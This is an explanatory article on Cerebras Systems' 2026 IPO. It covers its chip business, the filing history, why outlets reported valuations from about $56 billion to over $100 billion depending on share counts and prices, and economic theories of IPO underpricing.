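# The valuation of Cerebras after its 2026 IPO and the warnings of an AI bubble

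## Cerebras, its share sale and the basic terms of valuation

Cerebras Systems is a company in Sunnyvale, California, that designs very large processors for artificial intelligence. On 13 May 2026 it priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $185 a share. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day at $350. News outlets gave valuations of the company ranging from about $56 billion to more than $100 billion, although its 2025 revenue was about half a billion dollars. Market commentators were warning of an AI bubble, meaning that share prices had risen well above what the companies' future profits could justify and that buyers were counting on selling to someone else at a higher price.

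### The chip and its market

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin slice of silicon, and then cut the wafer into separate chips. Cerebras makes one chip from the whole wafer. Its current processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), is about the size of a dinner plate. The final prospectus for the share sale gives its area as 46,225 square millimeters (Cerebras, 2026), which is 58 times the area of Nvidia's B200. The B200 is a leading graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. Two inventions made such a large chip workable. Cerebras runs wiring across the lines where a factory would otherwise cut, so that 900,000 small computing units, or cores, act as a single processor. It also builds spare parts into the wafer, because every wafer has flaws, and the chip shuts off the flawed areas and routes around them. Cerebras builds each processor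 into a machine with its own power supply and cooling, the CS-3, and links many of these into supercomputers. Some customers buy the machines outright. Others rent computing time through Cerebras's cloud or a partner's, by the month or year, or by the token (the word fragment in which language models read and write). In 2025, hardware brought in $358.4 million, and cloud and other services brought in $151.6 million.

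The company's pitch to investors rested on inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer. GPU systems keep most of that memory outside the processor. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes on the chip, with 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 package. Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, but for years few customers cared about this speed, and its founders concede in the prospectus that "the market wasn't ready". Speed became more important after ChatGPT arrived, followed by models that reason through many intermediate steps before they answer. Every step lengthens the wait, which matters most when a programmer is working with a coding agent. Cerebras opened an inference service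 in 2024. Announcing a funding round, Cerebras (2025) claimed speeds more than 20 times those of Nvidia's GPUs, while the prospectus eight months later put the figure at "up to 15 times" on leading open-source models. Both figures come from the seller, though the funding announcement also quotes Micah Hill-Smith, the head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, who called Cerebras "consistently the fastest" of the providers it had tested.

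### From the first filing to the first trade

A company that wants to list in the United States must first register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances. Cerebras did this twice. The first time, it filed confidentially in August 2024 and publicly on 30 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras Files for IPO as It Challenges Nvidia in AI Chips (1)* (2024). The filing showed sales of $136.4 million in the first half of that year, up from $8.7 million a year earlier. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that 87% of the half-year's revenue came from one customer, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 also held a minority stake in Cerebras, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that examines foreign investments for security risks, opened a review. The panel eventually cleared the deal,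 but the offering had stalled.

Cerebras raised money privately instead. On 30 September 2025 it announced that investors led by Fidelity and Atreides had put in $1.1 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $8.1 billion, which includes the new cash. Three days later it withdrew its IPO filing, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported. The request to the SEC gave no reason except that the company did not intend to hold the offering "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). The chief executive, Andrew Feldman, soon admitted that not explaining the withdrawal had been a mistake. In a LinkedIn post, cited in a CNBC report that Newsio republished, he wrote that the business had improved and that Cerebras would file again with updated figures and strategy.

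In January 2026 Cerebras announced a contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that Cerebras valued at more than $20 billion. On 3 February it reported raising another $1 billion privately at a post-money valuation of about $23 billion (Cerebras, 2026). Excluding the new money, this valued the existing company at about $22 billion, up from $8.1 billion four months earlier. The price per share rose from about $36 in the autumn round to about $89 in the winter round and $185 in the IPO.

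Cerebras's second attempt at a listing took less than three months. The company filed confidentially in late February, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026), and publicly on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO (1)* (2026). It began marketing the shares on 4 May, raised the price range a week later, and set the offer price at $185 on the evening of 13 May. The offer price is what buyers in the IPO pay before trading starts. Reuters' *Cerebras shares skyrocket in debut as AI mania grips markets* (2026) reported that the first trade on 14 May was at $350, 89% above the offer price. The shares peaked near $385 that day, according to Analytics Insight's *Cerebras Stock Surges 68% as 2026’s Biggest IPO Draws Strong AI Demand* (2026), before closing at $311.07. The first-day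 return, measured from the offer price to the first close, was therefore 68%.

### How much Cerebras sold

Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185, for $5.55 billion. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, also had an option to buy another 4.5 million shares at the offer price less their discount, a common arrangement that lets them meet extra demand. They used the full option, which brought the total to 34.5 million shares and about $6.38 billion when the sale closed on 15 May (Cerebras, 2026). Press reports use both totals, each correct for its date.

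Cerebras sold new shares, so the proceeds went to the company and not to its earlier investors. In the prospectus, it expected to keep about $6.22 billion after the underwriters' discount and other costs if the underwriters exercised their option in full, more than twelve times its 2025 revenue. It set aside about $416 million for taxes on staff share awards and listed only general purposes for the rest, such as operating costs and capital spending. Buyers got little say in how the company would spend the money, because each share in the IPO carries one vote, each of the older Class B shares carries twenty, and the Class B holders kept about 99% of the voting power.

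Cerebras's IPO was the largest in the US in 2026 by money raised until June, when SpaceX raised $75 billion, a record according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time (1)* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO*, citing CNBC, called Cerebras's IPO the largest of a US technology company since Uber's in 2019, which raised around $8 billion. The Next Web named Snowflake's in 2020 instead, but that raised only $3.8 billion. If the electric-vehicle maker Rivian counts as a technology company, the last larger IPO was Rivian's in 2021, which raised about $12 billion. Cerebras's IPO was also the largest of any chip company in the United States, ahead of Arm's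 $5.23 billion in 2023, according to Capital Brief's *Cerebras nearly doubles in Nasdaq debut, capping largest US semiconductor listing*.

### Price, value, revenue and profit

The amount Cerebras raised is on record, but the value of the whole company has to be calculated. For example, an imaginary company called Marlow Kettles has 10 million shares, each a claim on one ten-millionth of the business. The share price is what the latest buyer paid, say $20. Market value is the share price times the number of shares, here $200 million.

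Over the past year, Marlow took in $10 million from customers (its revenue) and had $1 million left after costs (its profit). Dividing its $200 million market value by its yearly revenue gives a revenue multiple of 20. This is a trailing multiple, because it uses revenue Marlow has already earned. If analysts expect revenue of $20 million next year, the forward multiple, which uses that forecast, is 10. The company and its price are the same in both cases, so a multiple means little unless the reader knows which year's revenue it uses.

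Suppose Marlow's share price rises from $20 to $40 in one morning. Its market value doubles to $400 million and its trailing multiple rises to 40, although it has sold no more kettles. If 50,000 shares traded at $40, buyers spent $2 million, all of which went to the sellers. Market value rose by $200 million without anyone investing that amount, because it is the price of the latest trades multiplied by the total number of shares. The company itself receives money from a share sale only when it issues new shares, as in an IPO.

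A company's shares can also be counted in more than one way. Marlow's staff might hold options, which are rights to buy 2 million more shares at a fixed price. At $20 a share, Marlow is worth $200 million counting only its 10 million outstanding shares, those that somebody already holds. A fully diluted count also includes the shares that could still be issued, which brings the total to 12 million and the value to $240 million.

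A multiple of 20 can be reasonable. If Marlow's revenue grew tenfold, to $100 million, and it kept a fifth of that as profit, it would earn $20 million a year. A buyer who had valued it at $200 million would then have paid ten times its yearly profit. A high multiple therefore reflects a forecast of growth, which may be right or wrong.

Investors often prefer to divide a company's value by its profit, since profit is what shareholders can eventually receive, but this does not work well for Cerebras. The company reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025, but its operations lost $145.9 million, because research, sales and administration cost far more than the $199.1 million left after the direct costs of its products and services. The difference came from $390.7 million of other income, most of it an accounting gain on a liability under a forward contract. Without that gain, and leaving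 out the cost of paying staff in shares, Cerebras puts its 2025 result at a loss of $75.7 million. Press reports often give a profit of $87.9 million, which is the part of net income assigned to common shareholders under accounting rules. Most commentators used revenue instead, because whether Cerebras made a profit or a loss depends on which items are left out.

Cerebras had revenue of $24.6 million in 2022, $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. The trailing multiples of May 2026 are based on the 2025 figure. Revenue grew 76% that year, which is fast but slower than in the two previous years, when it more than tripled each year.

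### One company, several valuations

Nearly all the values that news outlets published around the IPO come from three share prices: the offer price, the price of the first trade and the first day's closing price.

| Share price | Shares counted | Market value | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 (offer price) | fully diluted | $56.4 billion | The Next Web |
| $311.07 (first close) | outstanding | nearly $70 billion | Analytics Insight |
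| $311.07 (first close) | fully diluted | about $86 billion | Analytics Insight |
| $311.07 (first close) | fully diluted | about $95 billion | GamesBeat |
| $350 (first trade) | fully diluted | $106.75 billion | Reuters |

These values are about 111 to 209 times 2025 revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) alone gave $56.4 billion, $67 billion and more than $100 billion. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO (3)* (2026) also gave $67 billion, as the value of outstanding shares at the close. Changes in the share price explain part of the spread, but the values at the close range from $67 billion to about $95 billion at the same price of $311.07. Even the two fully diluted figures at that price differ by about $9 billion.

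## How share counts turned one price into several valuations

Valuations of Cerebras at the first day's close differ because publishers multiplied the same price by different numbers of shares. Most of those numbers trace back to "The Offering" section of the final prospectus, where Cerebras gives the number of shares that would be outstanding after the sale and lists the shares excluded from that count.

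Cerebras had 215,110,345 shares outstanding after the IPO, made up of the 30 million it sold and 185,110,345 older ones. About 125 million of the older shares started as preferred stock that private investors bought in earlier funding rounds, and they converted into ordinary shares just before the sale closed. The underwriters' option raises the count to 219,610,345. Cerebras left out seven other items totaling 92.9 million shares.

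| Item | Shares (millions) | What still had to happen at the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding shares | 215.1 | Nothing |
| Staff options at an average of $4.97 | 28.4 | Holders pay the exercise price; some must also stay longer |
| Stock awards outstanding at the end of 2025 | 10.4 | Staff stay in their jobs |
| Stock awards granted in 2026 | 5.3 | Staff stay in their jobs |
| Founder awards | 9.0 | Market value reaches $75, $150 and $250 billion |
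| OpenAI warrant | 33.4 | Mostly, Cerebras delivers computing capacity to OpenAI |
| Warrant at $100 a share | 2.7 | Cerebras issues it, then the customer spends enough |
| Class N shares issued in 2026 | 3.7 | Nothing |
| Total | 308.0 | |

Cerebras also reserved 46.2 million shares for future staff awards and a staff share purchase plan. Nobody has a right to these shares yet, and none of the published valuations is high enough to include them.

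### How firmly each item belongs in the count

The non-voting Class N shares already existed when trading began. They are missing from the outstanding count only because Cerebras counted its ordinary shares as of 31 December 2025 and issued these later. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed in June, shows who received them. G42, the customer whose stake had delayed the first listing attempt, got about 3.5 million by using two warrants, which are rights to buy shares from the company at a fixed price. At one cent a share, G42 paid about $35,000 for shares worth $650 million at the offer price. A landlord that leased Cerebras a data center in Canada bought the other 168,509 at $89.02 each. Any count of outstanding shares should include all 3.7 million, which brings the total to 218.8 million before the underwriters' option.

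Staff options are nearly as certain to become shares. An option vests, or becomes the holder's to keep, once they have worked at Cerebras long enough. They must then pay the exercise price to get the share. About 21.5 million options had vested by 30 April 2026. With shares at $185 or more and an average exercise price of $4.97, hardly anyone would let one lapse.

Each of the 15.7 million ordinary stock awards is a promise to give an employee one share at no charge. For the employee to receive it, Cerebras had to go public or complete a similar event, and the employee had to stay, usually for one to four years. The IPO met the first condition, so most of these awards should become shares unless many employees leave.

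When 4.8 million earlier awards vested at the IPO, Cerebras withheld 2.2 million of the shares and paid the employees' tax in cash, so it issued only about 2.6 million new shares. If it treats the later awards the same way, 15.7 million awards will become roughly 8.3 million shares. Counting all 15.7 million is still closer to the real cost to shareholders, because the company would pay cash in place of the withheld shares.

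The case for counting the founder awards is much weaker. Andrew Feldman can receive 5.7 million shares and Sean Lie, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, 3.3 million. A third of each award vests when Cerebras's market value, averaged over 90 trading days, reaches $75 billion, another third at $150 billion and the last at $250 billion. Nothing can vest in the first six months, and anything unvested after nine years lapses.

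The marks are harder to reach than they look because the prospectus defines market value for these awards as the share price times the number of Class A shares alone. On 17 June 2026, Cerebras had 226.5 million shares outstanding, but only 92.1 million were Class A. Taken literally, the definition meant that the first mark required a share price of about $814, against $331 if every share counted. Class B shares generally become Class A when their holders sell them, so the required price falls as early investors sell. When it granted the awards, Cerebras used simulations to estimate the expected time to reach the three marks, which ranged from 3.4 to 5.9 years. A $56 billion valuation that includes all nine million award shares is inconsistent, since the last three million would exist only if Cerebras were worth $250 billion.

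The OpenAI warrant is the largest item. Its exercise price is a thousandth of a cent per share, or $334 for all 33.4 million. At the offer price those shares would be worth $6.2 billion, more than the $5.55 billion Cerebras raised before the underwriters' option. The warrant has three parts:

- 4.5 million shares vested in January 2026, when OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion.
- 5.6 million vest once Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion or OpenAI has paid certain fees, whichever comes first.
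- 23.4 million vest in steps as Cerebras delivers computing capacity, and the last of them only if OpenAI buys all the additional capacity it has an option on.

The vested shares can be counted as issued, even though OpenAI had not claimed any by the end of March. Cerebras already includes certain vested warrants of this kind when it calculates its loss per share, because the exercise price is nominal and it considers it probable that the shares will be issued.

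The $40 billion test was also close to being met at the offer price. Unlike the founders' marks, it counts every class of share, and it uses a 30-day average price. About 223 million shares were outstanding, including the underwriters' shares and the Class N shares, so the average had to exceed roughly $179. A month of trading near the first day's prices would release those 5.6 million shares.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, received the warrant at $100 a share. Cerebras had authorized it before the IPO but didn't issue it until June. A tenth vested immediately, and the rest vests as Amazon's payments to Cerebras pass set amounts within five years. Because AWS must pay $100 for each share, it would gain $85 per share at the $185 offer price, while OpenAI would gain the full $185.

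### Four prices and two counts

The table multiplies four prices by the two share counts that most publishers used. The fully diluted column uses 305.0 million shares, the number that the press figures imply, instead of the 308.0 million on Cerebras's list. The day's high of $386.34 comes from Converge Digest.

| Share price | 215.1 million outstanding shares | 305.0 million fully diluted shares |
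|---|---|---|
| $185.00 (offer price) | $39.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| $350.00 (first trade) | $75.3 billion | $106.8 billion |
| $386.34 (day's high) | $83.1 billion | $117.8 billion |
| $311.07 (first close) | $66.9 billion | $94.9 billion |

The fully diluted value is 42% higher in every row, which is a large difference to leave unlabeled. It is bigger than the fall in the share price from the day's high to the close.

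Most published figures fit one of these cells. Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026) gave a fully diluted valuation of $56.43 billion at the offer price. Reuters' later figure of $106.75 billion and GamesBeat's $95 billion also use the fully diluted share count, while the $67 billion in Bloomberg Law and SiliconANGLE is based on outstanding shares.

Bloomberg's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026) used the $39.8 billion valuation in a calculation. It valued the 8.1% of outstanding shares held by Benchmark, a venture capital firm, at about $3.2 billion, which puts the whole company at about $40 billion. Three days earlier, Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized US IPO* (2026) had also used outstanding shares, for a value of $34.4 billion at $160 a share. The share price had risen by 16% when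 Reuters reported a value of $56.43 billion two days later, but a reader comparing the two valuations might have thought the company's value had risen by 64%, because they used different share counts.

Analytics Insight's "nearly $70 billion" for outstanding shares at the close is too high for 215.1 million shares, but it fits a fuller count. Adding the underwriters' option brings the value to $68.3 billion, and adding the Class N shares as well brings it to $69.5 billion. Machine Herald's *Cerebras Prices IPO at $185, Pops 68% on Nasdaq Debut* (2026), an article written by an AI model, cites TechCrunch for $66 billion and the Motley Fool for $67 billion. The Motley Fool used 215.23 million shares, which gives $66.95 billion, so the two outlets may have rounded differently. Parameter (2026) described a value of just over $66 billion at the close as fully diluted, which must be a labeling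 error, because $66 billion at $311.07 a share corresponds to only 212 million shares, fewer than were outstanding.

Analytics Insight and Pipeline Road's *Cerebras Shares Close Up 68% at $311 on Nasdaq Debut* (2026) both gave a valuation of $86 billion at the close, which is the hardest figure to explain. It implies about 276 million shares, far from the total in either column. Removing the AWS warrant and the unvested part of the OpenAI warrant from the full list leaves 276.3 million shares, worth $86.0 billion. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and another combination could give a similar total. But it would also explain why two figures that outlets called fully diluted differed by $9 billion at the same price, since the 29.0 million unvested OpenAI shares were worth $9.0 billion at the close.

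### The treasury-stock method and the missing three million shares

The press count is about three million shares below the total on Cerebras's list. One possible reason is the treasury-stock method, a standard way of converting options and warrants into an equivalent number of new shares. An option holder pays the company to exercise, so each option costs the other shareholders somewhat less than a whole share. The method assumes that everyone whose exercise price is below the market price exercises, and that the company spends the money on buying back its own shares at the market price. Only the difference counts:

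added shares = number of options × (1 − exercise price ÷ share price)

At $185, holders of the 28.4 million staff options would pay Cerebras about $141 million, enough to buy back 0.8 million shares and leave 27.6 million. AWS would pay $270 million for its 2.7 million shares, enough to buy back 1.5 million and leave 1.2 million. OpenAI would pay $334, enough to buy back one share. The stock awards bring in no money, so they count in full. These buybacks would remove 2.2 million shares and reduce the total from 308.0 million to 305.8 million.

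This is close to the press count, but it doesn't fit the valuation at the first trade. As the share price rises, the same exercise money buys back fewer shares, so the diluted count should grow. At $350 it would be 306.8 million, for a value of $107.4 billion. Reuters' two figures imply 305.0 million shares at both $185 and $350, which suggests a fixed list of shares with something left out. The most likely omission is the AWS warrant, because Cerebras had not yet issued it. Without the warrant, the list comes to 305.3 million shares, which is still slightly too many and would have given $56.48 billion at the offer price instead of $56.43 billion. The people who gave Reuters the valuation may have used slightly different numbers for the staff awards.

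The method adjusts only for what holders pay. It doesn't show whether a warrant or an award will vest, which matters far more for Cerebras. The OpenAI warrant and the founder awards together cover 42.4 million shares and cost their holders almost nothing, so the method counts either all of these shares or none of them, depending on whether the analyst assumes the vesting conditions will be met.

Publishers also defined "fully diluted" differently. On 4 May Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) gave a fully diluted value of $35.7 billion at $120 a share, which implies 297.5 million shares. The list in the final prospectus comes to 306.0 million, even after reducing the offering from 30 million shares to the 28 million planned on 4 May. The treasury-stock method would remove only 3.4 million of those shares at $120, so Renaissance Capital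 must have left out other items or worked from different award numbers.

Cerebras's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its prospectus says the 30 million new shares would be 9.9% of the total if every item on the list became a share. That total is 308.0 million, of which 30 million is 9.7%, while 9.9% implies a total of about 303 million. Leaving out either the Class N shares or the 2026 stock awards would give 9.9%. The difference is small, but even a careful reader of the prospectus could arrive at more than one fully diluted count.

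### Which count answers which question

The outstanding share count, including the Class N shares, is the right one for measuring what the market was paying for existing shares. It is also the better basis for comparing Cerebras with other listed companies, because news outlets and stock-price pages usually quote market values based on outstanding shares. Comparing those values with Reuters' $106.75 billion figure for Cerebras makes the company look about 40% larger than it would if outstanding shares were used for both.

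A buyer who plans to hold the shares for years cares about Cerebras's future profit per share. The outstanding count makes that profit look too high, because most of the options and stock awards will have become shares by then. If Cerebras one day earned $3.08 billion a year, that would be $14.32 for each of the 215.1 million outstanding shares, but only $10 for each of the 308.0 million on the full list. A buyer who used the outstanding count would therefore expect 43% more profit per share than the full list allows.

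Share counts also affect comparisons with the earlier private rounds. The round that closed in February valued Cerebras at about $23 billion at $89.02 a share, which implies roughly 258 million shares. Only 185 million older shares were outstanding at the IPO, so the private valuation must have included options or other rights. Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* compared the $23 billion with the fully diluted $56.4 billion at the IPO and described the value as having more than doubled. The ratio is about 2.5, but part of the increase came from the 30 million new shares, for which Cerebras received cash. Using the $39.8 billion value gives a ratio of 1.7, which is too low because it leaves out rights that the private valuation included. The share price avoids both problems, and it rose to about 2.1 times its February level.

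A revenue multiple also depends on the share count used to calculate the valuation, so two multiples are comparable only if they use the same kind of count.

### Why unvested customer warrants are the hardest case

Staff options and stock awards will mostly become shares regardless of Cerebras's sales, unless the share price collapses. Customer warrants are harder to count because the number of shares depends on how much the customer buys. If OpenAI buys little, most of its warrant never vests. If it buys everything it has an option on, Cerebras gets far more revenue but divides the resulting profit among 33.4 million more shares.

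The unvested shares accounted for $5.4 billion of the fully diluted valuation at the offer price. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because OpenAI could not yet claim any of them. But buyers at $185, and still more at $350, were surely counting on large sales to OpenAI, and those sales would create the shares. Counting the sales but not the shares overstates each shareholder's portion of the profit.

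It is best to match the share count to the sales forecast. An analyst who expects OpenAI to buy the full 2 gigawatts of capacity should count the whole warrant, while one who expects only the 750 megawatts that OpenAI has committed to buy should leave out the shares tied to the rest. Cerebras made the same distinction in its accounts at the end of 2025. It judged the parts of the warrant tied to the loan, the committed capacity and the $40 billion test to be probable, and the part tied to additional capacity to be not probable.

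A rough middle estimate is about 281 million shares, worth about $87 billion at the first day's close. It includes the outstanding and Class N shares, the stock awards, the options as reduced by the treasury-stock method, and the probable OpenAI shares. Those OpenAI shares include about 8.8 million of the 23.4 million capacity shares, the portion that belongs to the committed capacity if the shares are assumed to be spread evenly over the 2 gigawatts. The estimate excludes the founder awards, the AWS warrant and the underwriters' option. The two headline values, $67 billion and $95 billion, therefore look like a low and a high estimate, with the high one somewhat closer to the middle figure.

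Customer warrants also lower the revenue used in a valuation multiple. They work as a discount, because the customer pays the contract price but also receives valuable shares, so Cerebras deducts their cost from its revenue over time. The deduction was only $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, but more will follow through October 2031. An analyst who includes the warrant shares in the market value and divides it by revenue after the deduction counts part of the discount twice.

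The deduction from revenue covers only part of the warrant's cost, because Cerebras measures that cost at the value the shares had when it granted the warrant. For OpenAI this was $82.02 a share, or $2.7 billion if the whole warrant vests. At the first day's close the same shares would have been worth $10.4 billion. The remaining $7.7 billion will never be deducted from revenue, so a valuation that leaves the warrant out of the share count omits it.

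## Why shares sold at $185 opened at $350

Cerebras and its banks set the $185 price after collecting orders from investors for nine days. The next day, a Nasdaq auction open to people who had received no shares in the IPO set the opening price at $350. Much of the gap comes from differences in who could take part and how many shares were for sale.

### Collecting orders

Banks price most large US IPOs by bookbuilding. The company publishes a price range and its executives present the business to big investors, while the banks record in a "book" how many shares each investor would buy. The banks then agree on a price with the company and decide who gets shares. No formula sets the price from the orders, and the banks can fill some orders in full and others not at all.

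On 4 May, Cerebras proposed selling 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, 29% to 40% above the price of its February funding round (Cerebras, 2026). The next day Morgan Stanley, the lead bank, was telling institutions to state how many shares they wanted and the highest price they would pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026). These limit orders show the banks how much demand would remain at each higher price. Bloomberg reported that on 11 May Cerebras raised the price range to $150 to $160 and the offering to 30 million shares. The final price of $185 was 16% above the top of the new range and 54% above the midpoint of the old one.

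Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 11 May that investors had ordered more than 20 times the shares available. Those orders therefore date from when the price range was still $115 to $125, and nobody outside the banks knows how many of those investors would still have bought at $185.

The figure also overstates how many shares investors wanted at $120. Twenty times 28 million is 560 million shares, more than twice as many as Cerebras had outstanding. Investors who expect the banks to cut their orders ask for more than they want. Suppose investors want 60 million shares when 30 million are on offer. If they all expect to receive a tenth of what they order, they order 600 million. The press then reports demand of 20 times the shares on offer, although investors want only twice that number.

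Investors can exaggerate their orders at little risk, because the banks can't accept any order until the registration takes effect, and investors can withdraw until then. Limit orders don't prevent this, since an investor can state an honest price and still inflate the number of shares. But ordering ten times too much carries some risk, because the banks might deliver it all, so few investors would do it unless they expected to resell at a profit. The 20-fold figure is therefore decent evidence that investors thought $120 was cheap, but it doesn't reliably show how many shares they wanted.

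### The opening auction

Nasdaq described its auction for new listings to the SEC in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2017). Investors can place buy and sell orders from 4 a.m., but nothing trades yet. Later in the morning, Nasdaq starts publishing the price that the current orders would produce, and investors can respond by adding or canceling orders. This lasts at least ten minutes and is followed by a waiting period of no fixed length. Trading starts only when the underwriter tells Nasdaq the shares are ready and approves the expected price. Nasdaq must also be able to fill every market order (an order to trade at whatever price results), and the final price must not differ from the expected price by more than a margin the underwriter chose.

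All opening trades take place at a single price, the one that Nasdaq calculates will maximize the number of shares traded. The orders in this table are invented.

| Price | Shares buyers want (millions) | Shares holders would sell (millions) | Shares traded (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| $300 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| $350 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $400 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The auction would open at $350, where five million shares would change hands. Most investors might think the company is worth far less, but they affect the price only if they own shares they can sell. The underwriter can delay the opening if the price looks unstable, but the orders still determine it.

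investingLive (2026) reported that Cerebras opened at $385. That is close to the day's high, and both Reuters and Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) gave $350. Anyone who bought in the auction and held until the close lost 11% that day.

### How 16% of the shares priced the rest

The free float, meaning the shares that people could trade, consisted mainly of the 34.5 million shares sold in the IPO, about 16% of the 219.6 million outstanding. According to the prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), employees below executive level could also sell up to 2.5 million shares from the first morning. Lock-up and similar agreements barred nearly all other holders, including venture capital firms, from selling that day, even if they thought the price was far too high. The closing price of $311 nevertheless valued the 185.1 million older shares at $57.6 billion.

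Edward Miller explained why this can matter in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Pessimists who own no shares can bet against a company only by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. When short selling is difficult, as it often is just after an IPO, optimists set the price. The fewer shares there are, the more optimistic the average holder can be. If holders in the table above offered three million more shares at every price, the auction would open at $300 instead of $350.

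The small float probably raised the price, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole rise. First, the prospectus gave the dates on which more shares would become available, so buyers could have allowed for them in May. Second, small floats are common. The yearly totals for US IPOs in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) imply that companies sold about 12% of their shares by value in 2025 and about 16% in 1999. Cerebras sold 14% on the same basis, which excludes the underwriters' option, so the size of its float doesn't explain why it rose so much more than other companies that sold a similar fraction.

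### The money left on the table

"Money left on the table" is the first day's gain per share multiplied by the number of shares sold. For Cerebras it was ($311.07 − $185) × 34.5 million, or about $4.35 billion, which is 29 times the $150 million the banks earned in fees. Ritter excludes the underwriters' option, which lowers the figure to $3.78 billion. The 72 US IPOs he counted in 2024 left a combined $3.72 billion.

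Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* explains that the gain went to the investors who received shares at the offer price. Most were probably institutions, but the banks have not published a list. The underwriters also set aside up to 1.5 million shares for long-serving employees and people chosen by Cerebras's managers, who could choose business contacts, friends and family. If this group bought its full allotment, its gain at the close was $189 million.

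Cerebras gave up money by selling its shares at $185, and most of that cost fell on its existing owners. At $311.07 a share, it could have raised the same $6.38 billion by selling 20.5 million shares instead of 34.5 million, and those owners would have kept 90% of the company instead of 84%.

Owners rarely protest the money they lose when an IPO is priced too low. In *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002), Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter suggested that this is because owners learn of the loss at the same moment they learn that they are much richer than they expected. Benchmark, whose stake Bloomberg put at 8.1%, lost about $350 million this way, but its stake was worth $5.4 billion at the first close, up from about $2.1 billion at the midpoint of the first price range.

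The $4.35 billion probably overstates what Cerebras could have collected. Collecting that much would have required investors to buy all 34.5 million shares from the company at $311.07, and part of the first day's excitement may have come from the jump itself. Investors who received shares at $185 also had to sell to keep the gain. By 11 November the price was about 45% below the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

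### Why banks set the offer price low

Economists call a positive first-day return underpricing, and they have been trying for decades to explain why companies seem to keep giving money away.

Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) argues that banks must price IPOs low on average to keep investors buying who can't tell good IPOs from bad ones. Suppose one of these investors orders 100 shares in every IPO. Better-informed investors crowd into the good ones, where the order yields only 10 shares, and avoid the bad ones, where it yields all 100. If good IPOs rise by $5 a share and bad ones fall by $5, the investor makes $50 on each good one and loses $500 on each bad one. Cerebras was hard to value and the banks rationed its shares heavily, as Rock's theory would predict. But Cerebras hardly needed a discount to attract uninformed buyers, because the press was already reporting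 20-fold demand two days before pricing.

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt look at the informed investors instead, in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989). An investor who would pay $200 has a reason to hide it, because admitting it pushes up the price. Banks therefore reward investors who bid high by giving them more shares and raising the price by less than the bids would justify. As this theory predicts, Kathleen Hanley found in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993) that companies that priced above their original range also had the largest first-day returns. The pattern continued from 2020 to 2025, when first-day returns averaged 51% for IPOs priced above the range, 21% for those within it and 6% for those below it, according to Ritter.

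Cerebras's limit orders, two price increases and large jump afterwards fit this account well, but the size of the jump is harder to accept. Investors would have received $4.35 billion for revealing their interest in an AI chipmaker when enthusiasm for AI chips was already public knowledge. Loughran and Ritter similarly objected in 2002 that offer prices also adjust only partly to public information, such as a rising stock market, which nobody needs to be paid to reveal.

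The banks' interests may explain some of the rest. David Baron argued in *A Model of the Demand for Investment Banking Advising and Distribution Services for New Issues* (1982) that banks know more than the company about demand, and that a low price saves them selling effort. Cerebras paid its underwriters 2.35% of the offer price, so each extra dollar a share would have brought Cerebras almost $34 million and the banks about $0.8 million. Investors who receive underpriced shares can repay a bank with far more than that in trading commissions, an incentive that Loughran and Ritter stressed in *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (2004). The underwriters also had a more legitimate reason for caution, since once they took any of the 30 million shares they had to pay for all of them.

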